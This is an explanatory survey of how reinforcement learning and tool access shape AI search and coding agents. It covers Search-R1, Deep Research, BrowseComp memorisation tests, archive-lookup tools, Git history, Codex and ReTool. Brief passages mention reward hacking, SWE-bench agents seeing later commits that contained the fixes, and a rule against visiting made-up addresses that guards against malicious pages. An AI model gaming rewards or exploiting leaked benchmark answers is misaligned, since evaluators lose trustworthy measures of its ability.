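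An attempt of this kind contains two sorts of text. The model wrote its reasoning, its queries and its answer, but the passages came from Wikipedia. Reinforcement learning normally adjusts the model's tendency to produce every token in a rewarded attempt. If a model writes 150 tokens and the engine returns 450, three quarters of the adjustment would concern words that the model never chose. Jin and colleagues removed these from the training signal, a step known as masking. In their main version the quantity that training maximises is

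*J* = Σ *I*(*t*) · *g*(*t*) / Σ *I*(*t*),

where the sums run over all tokens in the attempt. *I*(*t*) is 1 if the model wrote token *t* and 0 if the token came from the search engine. The term *g*(*t*) is positive when the model is becoming more likely to write a token that led to a better result than expected, with a cap on how much any one update can gain. The model still reads the retrieved passages and bases its next words on them. It just isn't trained to produce them.

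Averaged over seven question-answering tests, masking raised the share of answers that were exactly right from 34.3% to 43.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 26.2% to 30.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model. *R-Search* (2025), a related method, also masks the retrieved documents, but has the model write out the evidence it takes from them. It keeps that text in the training signal because the model itself chooses and restates the evidence.

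The next table compares Search-R1 with other ways of using the same family of models. Each figure is the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over the seven tests. Both versions trained with reinforcement learning started from models that had only been pretrained.

| Method | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 13.4 | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| Automatic search before answering | 27.0 | 30.4 | 28.1 |
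| Prompted to search, no extra training | 25.5 | 20.6 | 31.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search engine | 22.9 | 27.6 | 35.7 |
| Search-R1 | 30.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

The fairest test of what search added is to compare reinforcement learning with and without a search engine on the same questions. With search, the smallest model scored 7.4 points higher, the middle one 15.5 and the largest 12.2. The rest of the gain over answering from memory came from training without search. Some of that may be due to phrasing, since an exact-match reward also teaches a model to word its answers as the dataset does. In one published failure, the model read that Weezer's self-titled first album was often called "The Blue Album" but answered "Weezer". It earned no reward because the reference answer was "The Blue Album".

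Automatic search did about equally well at all three model sizes, whereas Search-R1 improved with each increase in size, which suggests that bigger models get more from the same training. The figures show no sign of a threshold. The skill also carried over to some extent to tests that weren't used in training, which made up five of the seven. On one of these, Bamboogle, the middle-sized model scored 43.2% with Search-R1 and 20.8% with automatic search. Every test used the same copy of Wikipedia, so the results are weak evidence about searching the open web.

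Developers still had to tune the number of passages each search returned. When Jin and colleagues trained the middle model with one passage per search instead of three, its average fell to 37.5%, and with five passages it was 40.0%. They suspect that one passage often misses the answer and that five bring in too much irrelevant text.

### Which search habits appeared on their own

Repeated searching is the clearest example of a habit that developers did not specify. In the first hundred training steps, the middle model's responses got shorter as it dropped filler. They then grew again because it was searching more often, and its reward rose too. The reward did not count searches, but the prompt allowed the model to search as much as it liked, and the software supported several rounds. Developers had made repeated searching possible, and training on the reward encouraged it, much as whole-task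 reward produced recovery from mistakes in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues.

The only evidence on how the trained model rewords its searches is a set of examples that Jin and colleagues picked, without giving counts. Asked which of two baseball executives was older, Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II, the model first searched for both names together. It then searched for Henry alone, found his date of birth, and searched for Hoyer's birth year. This sequence is sensible, and no reward directly covered it. But pretraining may account for much of the skill, and Jin and colleagues don't show how the untrained model would have worded its queries on the same questions.

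The Search-R1 paper also reports that the model checks its own conclusions. One question asked where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. A model trained without search guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. Search-R1 identified Britney Spears, found that she was born in McComb, Mississippi, and then ran another search on McComb before answering. The researchers call this self-verification. However, the model wrote that it was searching for the city and state, which it had just read, so the last search may have been an unnecessary extra step.

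The evidence for self-correction is even weaker. Jin and colleagues mention it as a result of earlier reinforcement learning without search, and in their own system the software inserts the sentence about rethinking. Some of their failed cases show the opposite. One question asked who directed a film starring Steve Cochran and Ray Teal. The model ran the same query twice without success, then added the name of the director Sam Peckinpah, which doesn't appear in the published extracts of its earlier results. The new query returned a passage about Peckinpah, and the model gave his name instead of the correct answer, Louis King.

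### What OpenAI disclosed about Deep Research

OpenAI released Deep Research, a much larger system of this kind, a month before *Search-R1*. It is an agent in ChatGPT that browses for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), it runs on a version of the reasoning model o3 that the company trained "end-to-end" by reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. OpenAI wrote that this training taught the model to plan a search over many steps, backtrack, and react to what it found.

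According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company created new browsing datasets to train the model. Some tasks had a correct answer that software could check, and more open-ended ones came with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A reasoning model graded both kinds. The system card says that reinforcement learning on these tasks taught the model the basic skills of searching, clicking, scrolling and interpreting files, as well as how to combine information from many websites into a report.

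In *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, two of the product's leaders explain why they trained it end to end. Josh Tobin had previously worked on agents in which people set the sequence of steps and a language model made decisions at certain points. He found that these were quick to build but soon failed in real use, because nobody could anticipate every situation. Isa Fulford doubted that anyone could write a program as flexible as the strategies the model had learned, and described some of its searches as "pretty creative".

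Fulford also said that much of the product's analytical ability came from o3, and Tobin called the high-quality datasets one of the hidden keys to its success. Other behaviors were designed. Deep Research asks the user clarifying questions before it starts because the team wanted more detailed requests. The Beam model described earlier developed a similar behavior as a side effect of training, and its developers had to suppress it.

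These accounts come from people with a product to promote, and they lack the ablation needed to separate o3's contribution from that of the browsing tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, OpenAI reported 26.6% for Deep Research and 9.1% for its earlier model o1, but the two differ in underlying model, training and tools. The announcement doesn't include the more useful comparison, with o3 using the same browser but without browsing training.

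The pages an agent could reach still depended on how it was engineered. According to its system card, Deep Research is not allowed to make up web addresses and visit them. This rule is intended to stop a malicious page from tricking it into sending out private information. The same rule would make it harder for an agent to retrieve an old copy of a page by typing its archive address.

### Why a high score can rest on memory

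Web search agents are usually tested on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions from OpenAI. According to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), people wrote the questions to be hard to solve but to have short answers that are easy to check. They also confirmed that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of Deep Research could solve them. A typical question gives obscure clues about a school, such as a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003, and asks for its name.

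A weakness of this design is that a model may recall the answer instead of finding it through search. Finding the school from the clues is hard, but checking whether a particular school fits them is fairly easy. If a model's pretraining text included enough about the school, the model may recall its name from the clues, search for that name, see that the dates match and answer. It gets the same score as an agent that knew nothing and worked its way to the answer through a dozen pages. This can happen even if the question itself was not in the training text, and later models tend to have absorbed more of the facts behind it.

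*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) first gave six recent models the BrowseComp questions without any tools, to measure how much they could answer from memory. It counted a question as correct if at least one of four attempts was right, which is generous to guessing. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% from memory and gained 28.5 points with tools. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 20.4% from memory but gained 49.4 points with tools. Their final scores were close, at about 73% and 70%, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied far more on searching.

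Fan and colleagues next used a search engine they controlled. On the live web, researchers can block particular sites, but they can't be sure of removing every page that supports an answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* pairs BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of documents, because changing search services make results hard to compare or explain. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) gives the benchmark's size as 830 questions and 100,195 documents, with human-checked labels for the documents that contain the evidence. Fan and colleagues deleted every document that supported a correct answer and left the irrelevant ones, including some that looked relevant, so the agents could still search but couldn't find the evidence.

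| Model | No tools (%) | Search, with the evidence removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |

Every model did worse with a useless search engine than with none. Fan and colleagues conclude that agents use search largely to confirm answers they already have, and falter when they find no confirmation. In their view, a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when its searches turn up nothing.

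That reading is reasonable, but the table is also consistent with others. An agent that always kept its remembered answers would have scored about the same in both columns. These agents evidently dropped some of theirs, either because they couldn't support them or because a misleading document led them to a different answer. Giving up an unsupported guess is often what a user would want. The test shows that MiniMax could answer many questions correctly from memory but abandoned most of those answers after searching.

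The agents' search records are better evidence of where the queries come from. Fan and colleagues traced the key information in each query to the place where it first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries were based on something the model had come up with in its own reasoning, and the share passed 60% later in the search. The made-up Peckinpah query in *Search-R1* is an example of this. When a search returned a supporting document, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds between 24.7% and 32.2% of the time. People also search on hunches, and questions made of vague clues encourage this, but the low use of good evidence is harder to excuse.

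### New questions that memory can't answer

To keep agents from answering from memory, Fan and colleagues had people write 335 new questions. Each depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before they built the set. They drew these facts from continuously updated databases of news, films, video games, security flaws, sports matches and earthquakes, and dropped any event that had attracted wide attention. Checkers threw out a question if they could replace all of its recent sources with older ones, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes.

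Only one clue in a question has to be new. For example, one question asks for the year of a flaw in an email-marketing tool, and the answer is 2020. To identify that flaw, the solver must first find a different one, disclosed in 2026, and then look for a flaw whose severity score is 0.7 points higher.

Without tools, all the models scored below 2%. The next table gives the results with tools for eleven models, averaged over four attempts at each question.

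| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
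| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but these figures range from 13.8 to 35.8. DeepSeek v3.2 moved from last place to sixth, and MiniMax, which had remembered the most, came last. Fan and colleagues say that the old rankings no longer reliably predict the new ones. That's a little strong, since the rank correlation between the two tests is still 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart.

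Memory may explain some of the drop, because the new questions don't seem to be harder for people. A separate group of annotators, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried and 31% of the new ones. The agents had also solved many BrowseComp questions in just a few steps, but they no longer solved many questions that quickly in the new set. This fits the idea that they had been confirming remembered answers.

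But if memory were the whole explanation, the models that remembered most should have had the biggest drops. MiniMax answered more than twice as many questions without tools as Kimi-K2.5, yet its drop was only 2.3 points bigger. Memory could still help in ways that a test without tools doesn't measure, such as by suggesting a good first query when the model can't name the answer. The agents' search service may also have been worse at finding recent, obscure pages than older ones. The human comparison wouldn't show this if the annotators used a different search engine.

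The *EvoBrowseComp* benchmark (2026) has 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. A team of AI agents writes them from recent information, so the developers can easily keep replacing them. Leading models scored below 50% with web tools and below 11% without them.

The drop in scores can make the agents look worse at searching than they are. On LiveBrowseComp, they needed their tools for almost every correct answer, because they scored less than two points from memory alone. GPT 5.4 still answered 43.2% of the questions correctly, and eight of the eleven models beat the human annotators' 31%.

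## Archive lookup: old web pages, article revisions and code history

A search engine leads an agent to the current versions of pages, but some questions depend on what a page used to contain. A user might ask who sat on a company's board in March 2021, and the company may have since rewritten the page that listed its directors. The agent then needs a copy of the page saved around that date.

An agent also needs a stored copy when a link is dead, but it can't always tell that the link is dead. Web servers send a status code with each reply, and 200 means success. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested made-up addresses on about 1,500 sites, and 13.1% of the sites that replied sent a 200. The same study fetched 4,795 pages that support claims in ExpertQA, a set of expert-checked answers. A simple fetching program got a 200 for 52.1% of them, but by automatic labelling 23.2%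 of those replies lacked the page's main content, so the program could read about 40% of the pages.

### How a lookup works

The best-known store of old web pages is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library. It has saved more than 900 billion pages since 1996, according to *PixelConfig* (2026), a study that used it to trace tracking code on health websites. A stored copy's address combines the archive's own address, a timestamp and the page's original address, so anyone who knows the pattern can write one by hand. The timestamp 20240901000408, for example, means 00:04:08 on 1 September 2024.

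Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Dynamic Tool Creation and Cross-Task Experience Sharing Through Cognitive Memory Architecture*, print a complete lookup function of under a hundred lines:

1. The function starts from an address and a date. The example is an online magazine's home page on 4 November 1996.
2. It sends both to the Wayback Machine, which replies with the address and timestamp of the closest snapshot, if there is one.
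3. It downloads the snapshot and strips out scripts and anything the archive added to the page.
4. It prints the snapshot's date, the page title and the first 3,000 characters of text.

The agent has to check the snapshot's date in the last step, because the closest snapshot may be months away from the date it asked for. If the company changed its board in February 2021 and the closest snapshot is from November 2020, the agent will have the wrong list. It could also miss a name that comes after the first 3,000 characters.

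A lookup also needs an address to start from. *GovScape* (2025), a search system for archived government documents, reports that looking up a single address is still the main way to use web archives, although keyword search is spreading. An agent therefore usually has to find the address on the live web first, and even then the archive may have no copy. *PixelConfig* looked for only two snapshots a year of each site's landing page, because the Wayback Machine limits how fast anyone can request pages and stores inner pages inconsistently. It retried each snapshot ten times. News coverage may get worse. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (2026) reports that major publishers have begun to restrict the archive's crawlers, often because they fear that AI companies will train on the copies.

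### Archive tools and instructions in MiroFlow

Some developers have built archive lookup into their agents. *MiroFlow* (Su, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source harness for research agents. Its standing instructions for benchmark runs include a warning that ordinary search engines return current pages and that "archived webpage search is essential for retrieving content as it appeared in the past". The instructions therefore supply the idea of using an archive, but the model still has to identify which questions are about the past.

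The matching tools appear in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments ran on MiroFlow.

| Tool | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `search_archived_webpage` | A page's address, with a year, month and day | Address, timestamp and status of a Wayback Machine copy |
| `search_wiki_revision` | The subject of a Wikipedia article, a year and a month, and optionally a maximum number of revisions | The article's revisions from that month, with their timestamps and addresses |

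The date is optional in the first tool's description, but the tool's formal rules require a year, month and day, so a model that followed the description and left out the date would break them. If a question gives only a month, the model has to pick a day. Both tools return addresses, so the agent must then open the old page with another tool.

Nobody has measured how much the archive tools or the instruction contribute. Su and colleagues ran ablations with GPT-5 on GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions for AI assistants, but did not test archive lookup separately. The score fell from 71.9% to 68.5% when they removed task hints, formatting rules and summary requirements from the prompts, and to 69.0% when they removed automatic retries.

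One of their failed runs shows how much the model has to do itself when using the tool. The task was to find how many revisions a video game's Wikipedia page had before the month of the game's release. The model went through the revision history one month at a time, until it left out the closing tag of a call. The software returned an error message with an instruction to check the call's format. The model took this to mean that the records for those dates were unavailable, stopped searching and answered 13. The revisions it had already listed added up to 22, and the correct answer was 60.

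A harness can also build its own small archive. *Web$hell* (2026) saves each page that an agent opens during a task. If the page changes after the agent clicks something, the harness saves the new state separately and keeps the old one readable. The agent can then reread what it has already seen, but it can't recover anything from before the task began.

### Errors in choosing tools

Yu and colleagues ran MiroThinker-30B, an open model built for research tasks, on about 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. They had GPT-5 compare what the agent said it wanted to do at each step with the call it made. Two of their error categories concern the choice of tool:

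- In a tool-function mismatch, the agent uses a tool for something it doesn't do. In one case the agent wrote "Open the page" and then typed the page's full address into Google search instead of using the tool that opens pages.
- In a domain tool misalignment, it goes to the wrong specialised source, for example by looking up a scientific preprint's catalogue number in Wikipedia.

The next table gives each error as a share of all steps, worked out from their counts.

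| Benchmark | Tool-function mismatch (%) | Domain tool misalignment (%) | Call that software could not parse (%) | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 9.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 17 |
| BrowseComp-zh (in Chinese) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 0.1 | 42 |
| GAIA (text-only questions) | 28.1 | 26.7 | 0.1 | 63 |
| xBench-DeepSearch | 14.9 | 8.4 | 0.3 | 73 |

The agent almost always wrote calls that the software could parse, but it often chose the wrong tool. In Yu and colleagues' counts, GAIA had a much higher error rate than xBench-DeepSearch, with some kind of error in 72% of its steps, although they write that xBench-DeepSearch had the highest concentration of errors. The agent still answered 63% of the GAIA questions correctly, so many of these errors probably only wasted a step. It hit a missing page on only 42 of about 19,600 steps and a site that blocked it on 1,127, although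 GPT-5 may have overlooked missing pages that returned a 200 status code.

These figures are hard to apply to archive tools in particular, because Yu and colleagues don't report errors for those tools separately and it's unclear whether the agent had them. The main text describes only two tools, one for searching and one for fetching pages, while the instructions to GPT-5 list seven, including both archive tools. If the agent really had two, GPT-5 may have counted errors against it for not using tools it didn't have. But one failed call to Google search included a setting that belongs to the Wikipedia page reader, which suggests that the agent had been given the longer list, either in these runs or in training.

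### What a model can do without an archive tool

If a developer removes the archive tools and the instruction but leaves a browser that accepts any address, a model that learned the address pattern in pretraining could still enter the address of a stored copy. With a shell, which lets it run commands and programs, it could write the whole lookup itself. Large models have probably seen the pattern thousands of times, because many Wikipedia references link to Wayback Machine copies. But some developers rule out made-up addresses, as OpenAI did with WebGPT and Deep Research.

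People wrote the Wayback Machine lookup function that Liu and colleagues print, so it is not evidence that agents can do this unaided. Their system, SMITH, does write other tools itself. One agent plans, a second writes Python code and a third checks the results, until the code works. The system then stores the program and retrieves it for similar tasks. But the appendix lists `parse_archived_webpage` among the "manually crafted tools" and describes the printed code as human-crafted. The function's description includes a fallback for pages with no stored copy, which is to look for historical information on the current site or search Google.

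SMITH's agents wrote many of their own tools. The largest group of these tools searched for and fetched information from the web. The agents also installed software packages that nobody had set up for them, including one for reading Wikipedia's page markup. Fetching a stored page is much like fetching a live one, so they could very likely have written an archive lookup if asked. The paper can't show whether they would have thought of it themselves, because they had an example from the start.

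Removing the supplied material, which Liu and colleagues call cold-start demonstrations, lowered the GAIA score from 81.8% to 60.0%, the largest drop in their ablations. They didn't test the archive function on its own. As the tasks went on, the system increasingly retrieved programs written by agents instead of the human ones. An archive tool that an agent wrote late in such a run might well be an adaptation of the supplied function.

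Older evidence suggests that agents needed help to think about dates. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked agents to fill in missing words in the abstracts of scientific papers, using a Google search limited to certain dates. The agents tended to reset the date until told not to.

In a second test, the agents could choose among search tools that each covered a different year. Telling them to reason step by step led them to try more dates. For papers from 2015, this instruction raised the similarity between GPT-4-turbo's output and the original abstract from 0.783 to 0.859, but lowered it from 0.794 to 0.607 for GPT-3.5-turbo, the weaker model. Both models are long out of date, and a date limit on a search is simpler than an archive, so current agents may behave quite differently.

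### A test that would settle the question

No published controlled test appears to have examined whether agents turn to an archive without being told to. The benchmark whose name comes closest, *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), tests how agents handle changes in web design. It includes three websites, each in six designs modelled on archived pages from different eras, and sets agents the same 231 goals on every version. Agents working from screenshots were vulnerable to changes of design. That matters for reading old pages, but the agents never had to look for one.

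A suitable test would run the same model in four set-ups:

| Set-up | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Archive tool and instruction | The engineered ability |
| Archive tool, no instruction | Whether the model recognises that it needs an old copy |
| Ordinary browser that accepts any address | Whether the model thinks of an archive and can form the address |
| The same browser with archives blocked | How many answers come from memory or from other pages |

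Questions that test archive lookup should concern pages that changed after the model's training data ended, and their answers should survive only in stored copies. Researchers could host a fixed set of snapshots themselves to avoid the Wayback Machine's gaps and request limits. They should record separately whether the agent tried an archive, formed a working address, checked the snapshot's date and answered correctly. Otherwise, an agent that never tries an archive would get the same score as one that misreads the date.

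Running the third set-up on several sizes of one model would show whether the ability depends on scale. Comparing each model before and after post-training would show what post-training added, which matters because a developer may have trained on this kind of question. Repeating the test with an invented archive that has its own address pattern and a help page explaining it would help distinguish a general habit of looking for older copies from knowledge of the Wayback Machine's pattern alone.

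### Version history as an archive of code

Coding agents usually have an archive at hand because most software projects use Git, a program that stores each saved set of changes, called a commit, with its date, author and a short message. Git keeps every committed version of the code, so an agent can retrieve the exact one it wants, whereas the Wayback Machine may have only the closest one. An agent with a shell can run Git's own commands, so it needs no special tool.

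Suppose a program's monthly totals have been wrong since some unknown date. The agent can list the commits that touched the relevant file, print the file as it stood before each one, and read the commit messages to find the reasons for each change. If that doesn't reveal the cause, it can check the totals in the version halfway through the history, then repeat the search in the half that contains the faulty change. With 1,000 commits, this takes about ten tests.

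Git's manual and many years of forum answers are public, so models probably learned Git commands in pretraining. Training on software tasks, like the training Reflection AI gave Beam, could then teach a model when checking the history helps. Researchers could measure how much an agent relies on the history by giving it the same tasks with the history deleted. This is far easier than the web test because they control the whole repository.

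Benchmark designers have to limit how much of a project's later history agents can see. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs from real software projects, people found that some agents could see later commits, including the fixes, and the maintainers then removed those commits from the test environments.

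## Writing code and running it

An agent that can run Git commands can usually also run programs it has written. A language model can write a program without any tools, because a program is text. To run the program, it needs an interpreter, which is software that carries out a program's instructions, and developers have to connect one through the harness. Whether the model makes good use of the program's output depends on its training, and researchers have often described this ability as emergent.

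### Writing code: data and size

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, created Codex by training OpenAI's GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters further on public code from GitHub, a website where programmers store software. To test it, they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small problems in the programming language Python. They wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contains solutions to many published ones. Each problem gives a function's name, its inputs and a description in English, and the model has to write the function. A solution counts only if it passes all of the problem's unit tests, which check the function's output on particular inputs.

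| Model | Parameters | Code in its training | Problems solved in one attempt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 billion | No special selection | 0 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8% of a mixed collection of text | 11.6 |
| Codex | 12 million | 159 GB of Python files | 2.0 |
| Codex | 85 million | Same | 8.2 |
| Codex | 300 million | Same | 13.2 |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | Same | 21.4 |
| Codex | 12 billion | Same | 28.8 |
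| Codex-S | 12 billion | Same, then selected functions with tests | 37.7 |

Training data mattered more than model size. The smallest Codex solved a few problems, while a GPT model a thousand times its size solved none. GPT-J did about as well as a Codex with a twentieth of its parameters. Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that starting from a model already trained on ordinary text didn't improve the final result, although it made training faster. They suggest that the code collection was large enough to make up for the lack of earlier training on text.

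The score rose with model size without any sudden jump, gaining an average of 2.7 points for each of the roughly ten doublings from 12 million to 12 billion parameters. The model's prediction error on unseen code also fell smoothly, in proportion to *N*^−0.13 for a model with *N* parameters, so each doubling cut it by about 9%. Writing code was therefore not scale-emergent in Wei and colleagues' sense, at least in models trained on this much code.

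Codex-S improved on Codex through further training on deliberately chosen examples. Much of GitHub consists of scripts, configuration files and pieces of larger programs, which have little to do with writing one function from a description. The researchers therefore collected about 50,000 problems with tests from programming contests and open-source projects, dropped any that Codex failed to solve in 100 attempts, and trained the model on the rest.

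Codex was weak on long instructions. When Chen and colleagues chained simple operations together, such as converting text to lowercase and then removing every third character, each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. This is roughly what we would expect if each step succeeded independently between a third and half of the time. Codex also wrote worse code when the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt told it to write correct code, and this gap widened as the models grew. This unintended behaviour follows from training a model to continue text in the style of what came before.

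By 2024 GPT-4o could solve 82.8% of the problems in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, when given three separate attempts. By 2026 developers were testing agents on faults in whole software projects. In May 2025 OpenAI added a note to its web page *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021) announcing a newer system, also called Codex, that works on many software engineering tasks at once.

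### What running a program adds

Chen and colleagues had Codex-S write 100 solutions to each HumanEval problem. When they kept the solution to which the model gave the highest average probability, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems. When they ran all 100 and kept one that passed the tests, they solved 77.5%. The same tests graded the answers, so 77.5% is the most that any way of choosing among these solutions could achieve. The gap shows that choosing by probability often missed a correct program that the model had written.

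They report such results as pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. They drew *n* = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the *c* correct ones and computed

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If 2 of the 200 attempts are correct, pass@1 is 1% but pass@100 is about 75%. Repeated guessing is thus a strong strategy. Before crediting a model with learning from an error message, researchers need to know how it would have done with the same number of fresh attempts.

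In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared two ways for a model to use three attempts at a problem from CodeContests, a set of hard competitive programming problems. The model either wrote three separate solutions, or wrote one, saw the results of some public tests, and could revise it twice. They then trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models by reinforcement learning to use this feedback, and repeated the comparison.

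| Model | Three separate attempts (%) | Three attempts with feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 11.8 | 10.5 |
| The same after training | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| The same after training | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 25.3 | 24.3 |

Without the extra training, feedback made almost no difference, even for GPT-4o, and the Llama models often just repeated their previous solution. These models are now old, and newer ones may well use feedback without extra training, since their developers have probably already trained them on similar tasks.

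### ReTool: examples first, then reward

In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), most of them at ByteDance, trained a model to use a Python interpreter while solving mathematics problems. Their main model was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

Feng and colleagues began with supervised fine-tuning. They collected written solutions to mathematics problems and prompted a language model to replace hand calculations with short programs and their results, leaving the rest of the reasoning unchanged. They then discarded any solution with the wrong final answer. The set was small. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (2026), which reran the method, used 2,000 examples that Feng and colleagues had supplied. The model learned from these examples how to format calls to the interpreter and which kinds of calculation were worth handing over.

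The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which each training step works much as in Search-R1, but with a Python interpreter in place of the search engine. When the model finishes a program, the software runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no damage, and adds the output or error message to the text. The model may write more programs before it gives a final answer, which earns a reward of +1 if correct and −1 if not. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, again using only the text that the model wrote.

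The adjustment depends on how the attempt compares with what the algorithm expected. If the model usually solves a problem half the time, its average reward is 0, so a correct attempt is 1 better than expected. If it usually solves the problem nine times out of ten, the average is 0.8, and a correct attempt is only 0.2 better. Call this difference the advantage, *A*. For each token, the algorithm tries to increase

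min( *ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) · *A* ),

where *ρ* is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds *ρ* within the stated range. Suppose *ε* is 0.2 and *A* is 1. Raising the token's probability by 20% gives a value of 1.2, and raising it by 50% also gives 1.2, so the algorithm gains nothing by going further. This limit keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much.

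The reward doesn't include any term for code. Feng and colleagues left out a bonus for programs that run, partly to avoid reward hacking, where a model finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task well. In *ToRL*, Li, Zou and Liu (2025) tried a penalty of 0.5 for code that failed to run and saw no improvement. They suspect the penalty pushed the model towards trivially simple programs. Gehring and colleagues used a small penalty of 0.2 because their models had started to write invalid code in early attempts.

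### The scores

Feng and colleagues tested the model on the 2024 and 2025 papers of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard contest for school students with 30 questions a year. They ran the model on each paper 32 times and averaged the results.

| Version of the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 26.7 | 11.9 |
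| Supervised examples with code, no reinforcement learning | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Text-only examples and reinforcement learning, no interpreter | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| ReTool (both stages, with interpreter) | 67.0 | 49.3 |

The comparison with text-only reinforcement learning is fair in one important way, because the text-only version had its own supervised stage without code. It also trained for 1,080 steps, while ReTool trained for 400. The interpreter added 27 points on the 2024 test and about 13 on the 2025 test. Each test has 30 questions, so the gains are roughly eight questions in 2024 and four in 2025.

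The supervised examples mattered less in a smaller model. Feng and colleagues repeated the training on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model built for programming, which initially scored 10.0% on the 2024 paper. The examples raised this to 14.7%, and reinforcement learning then took it to 46.0%.

Two other experiments left out the supervised stage. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters directly after pretraining, with a prompt that asked for programs. The share of answers containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps, and the high starting share shows that the models had evidently picked up much of the habit in pretraining. *Agent RL Scaling Law* (2025) describes the same approach with the general Qwen2.5 model, which had no special mathematics training and ended up using code in 89% of its answers. The ready-made chat version of Qwen2.5 never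 wrote any, even with the interpreter available. Reward alone can therefore teach a model to use an interpreter, and ReTool's examples were a shortcut.

### How often, how early and how well the model used code

During ReTool's reinforcement learning, the share of answers with code rose to nearly 98%, and the average amount of code per answer grew almost fivefold. Answers nevertheless shrank from roughly 10,000 tokens to 6,000, because a few lines of Python replaced long calculations in words. The first program also came earlier in the answer, by at most about a tenth of the answer's length.

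It's less clear how much better the programs got. Feng and colleagues asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether each program in the 2024 answers had helped to solve the problem. It judged 406 of 471 programs helpful before reinforcement learning (86%) and 4,468 of 5,010 afterwards (89%). The trained model wrote about ten times as many programs, but each was only slightly more likely to help. The last program in a correct answer almost always ran without an error, while the last program in a wrong answer failed more often as training went on. A failed program may cause a wrong answer, but harder problems probably also lead to both failed programs and wrong answers.

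### Is self-correction emergent?

Feng and colleagues report that their model can correct its own code after a crash. In their example, it wrote a program to test a method of making change with coins, but the program called a function, `greedy`, that it hadn't defined. The interpreter returned an error naming the missing function. The model wrote "Oops, the functions need to be defined in the same scope", added the definition and ran the program successfully. The researchers call this an emergent ability and an "aha moment" because their training data contained no explicit examples of correcting code.

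Rewarding right answers would make such behaviour more common. Suppose that after a crash the model reaches the right answer 20% of the time if it ignores the error and 60% if it repairs the program. With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the average reward is −0.6 for ignoring the error and +0.2 for repairing the program, so training makes repairs more likely. The developers also made repair possible by returning error messages and letting the model run more than one program. In Li and colleagues' default setting, the software ran only one program per answer, so the model could never run a repaired version. When they allowed two, average accuracy rose by about 2 points.

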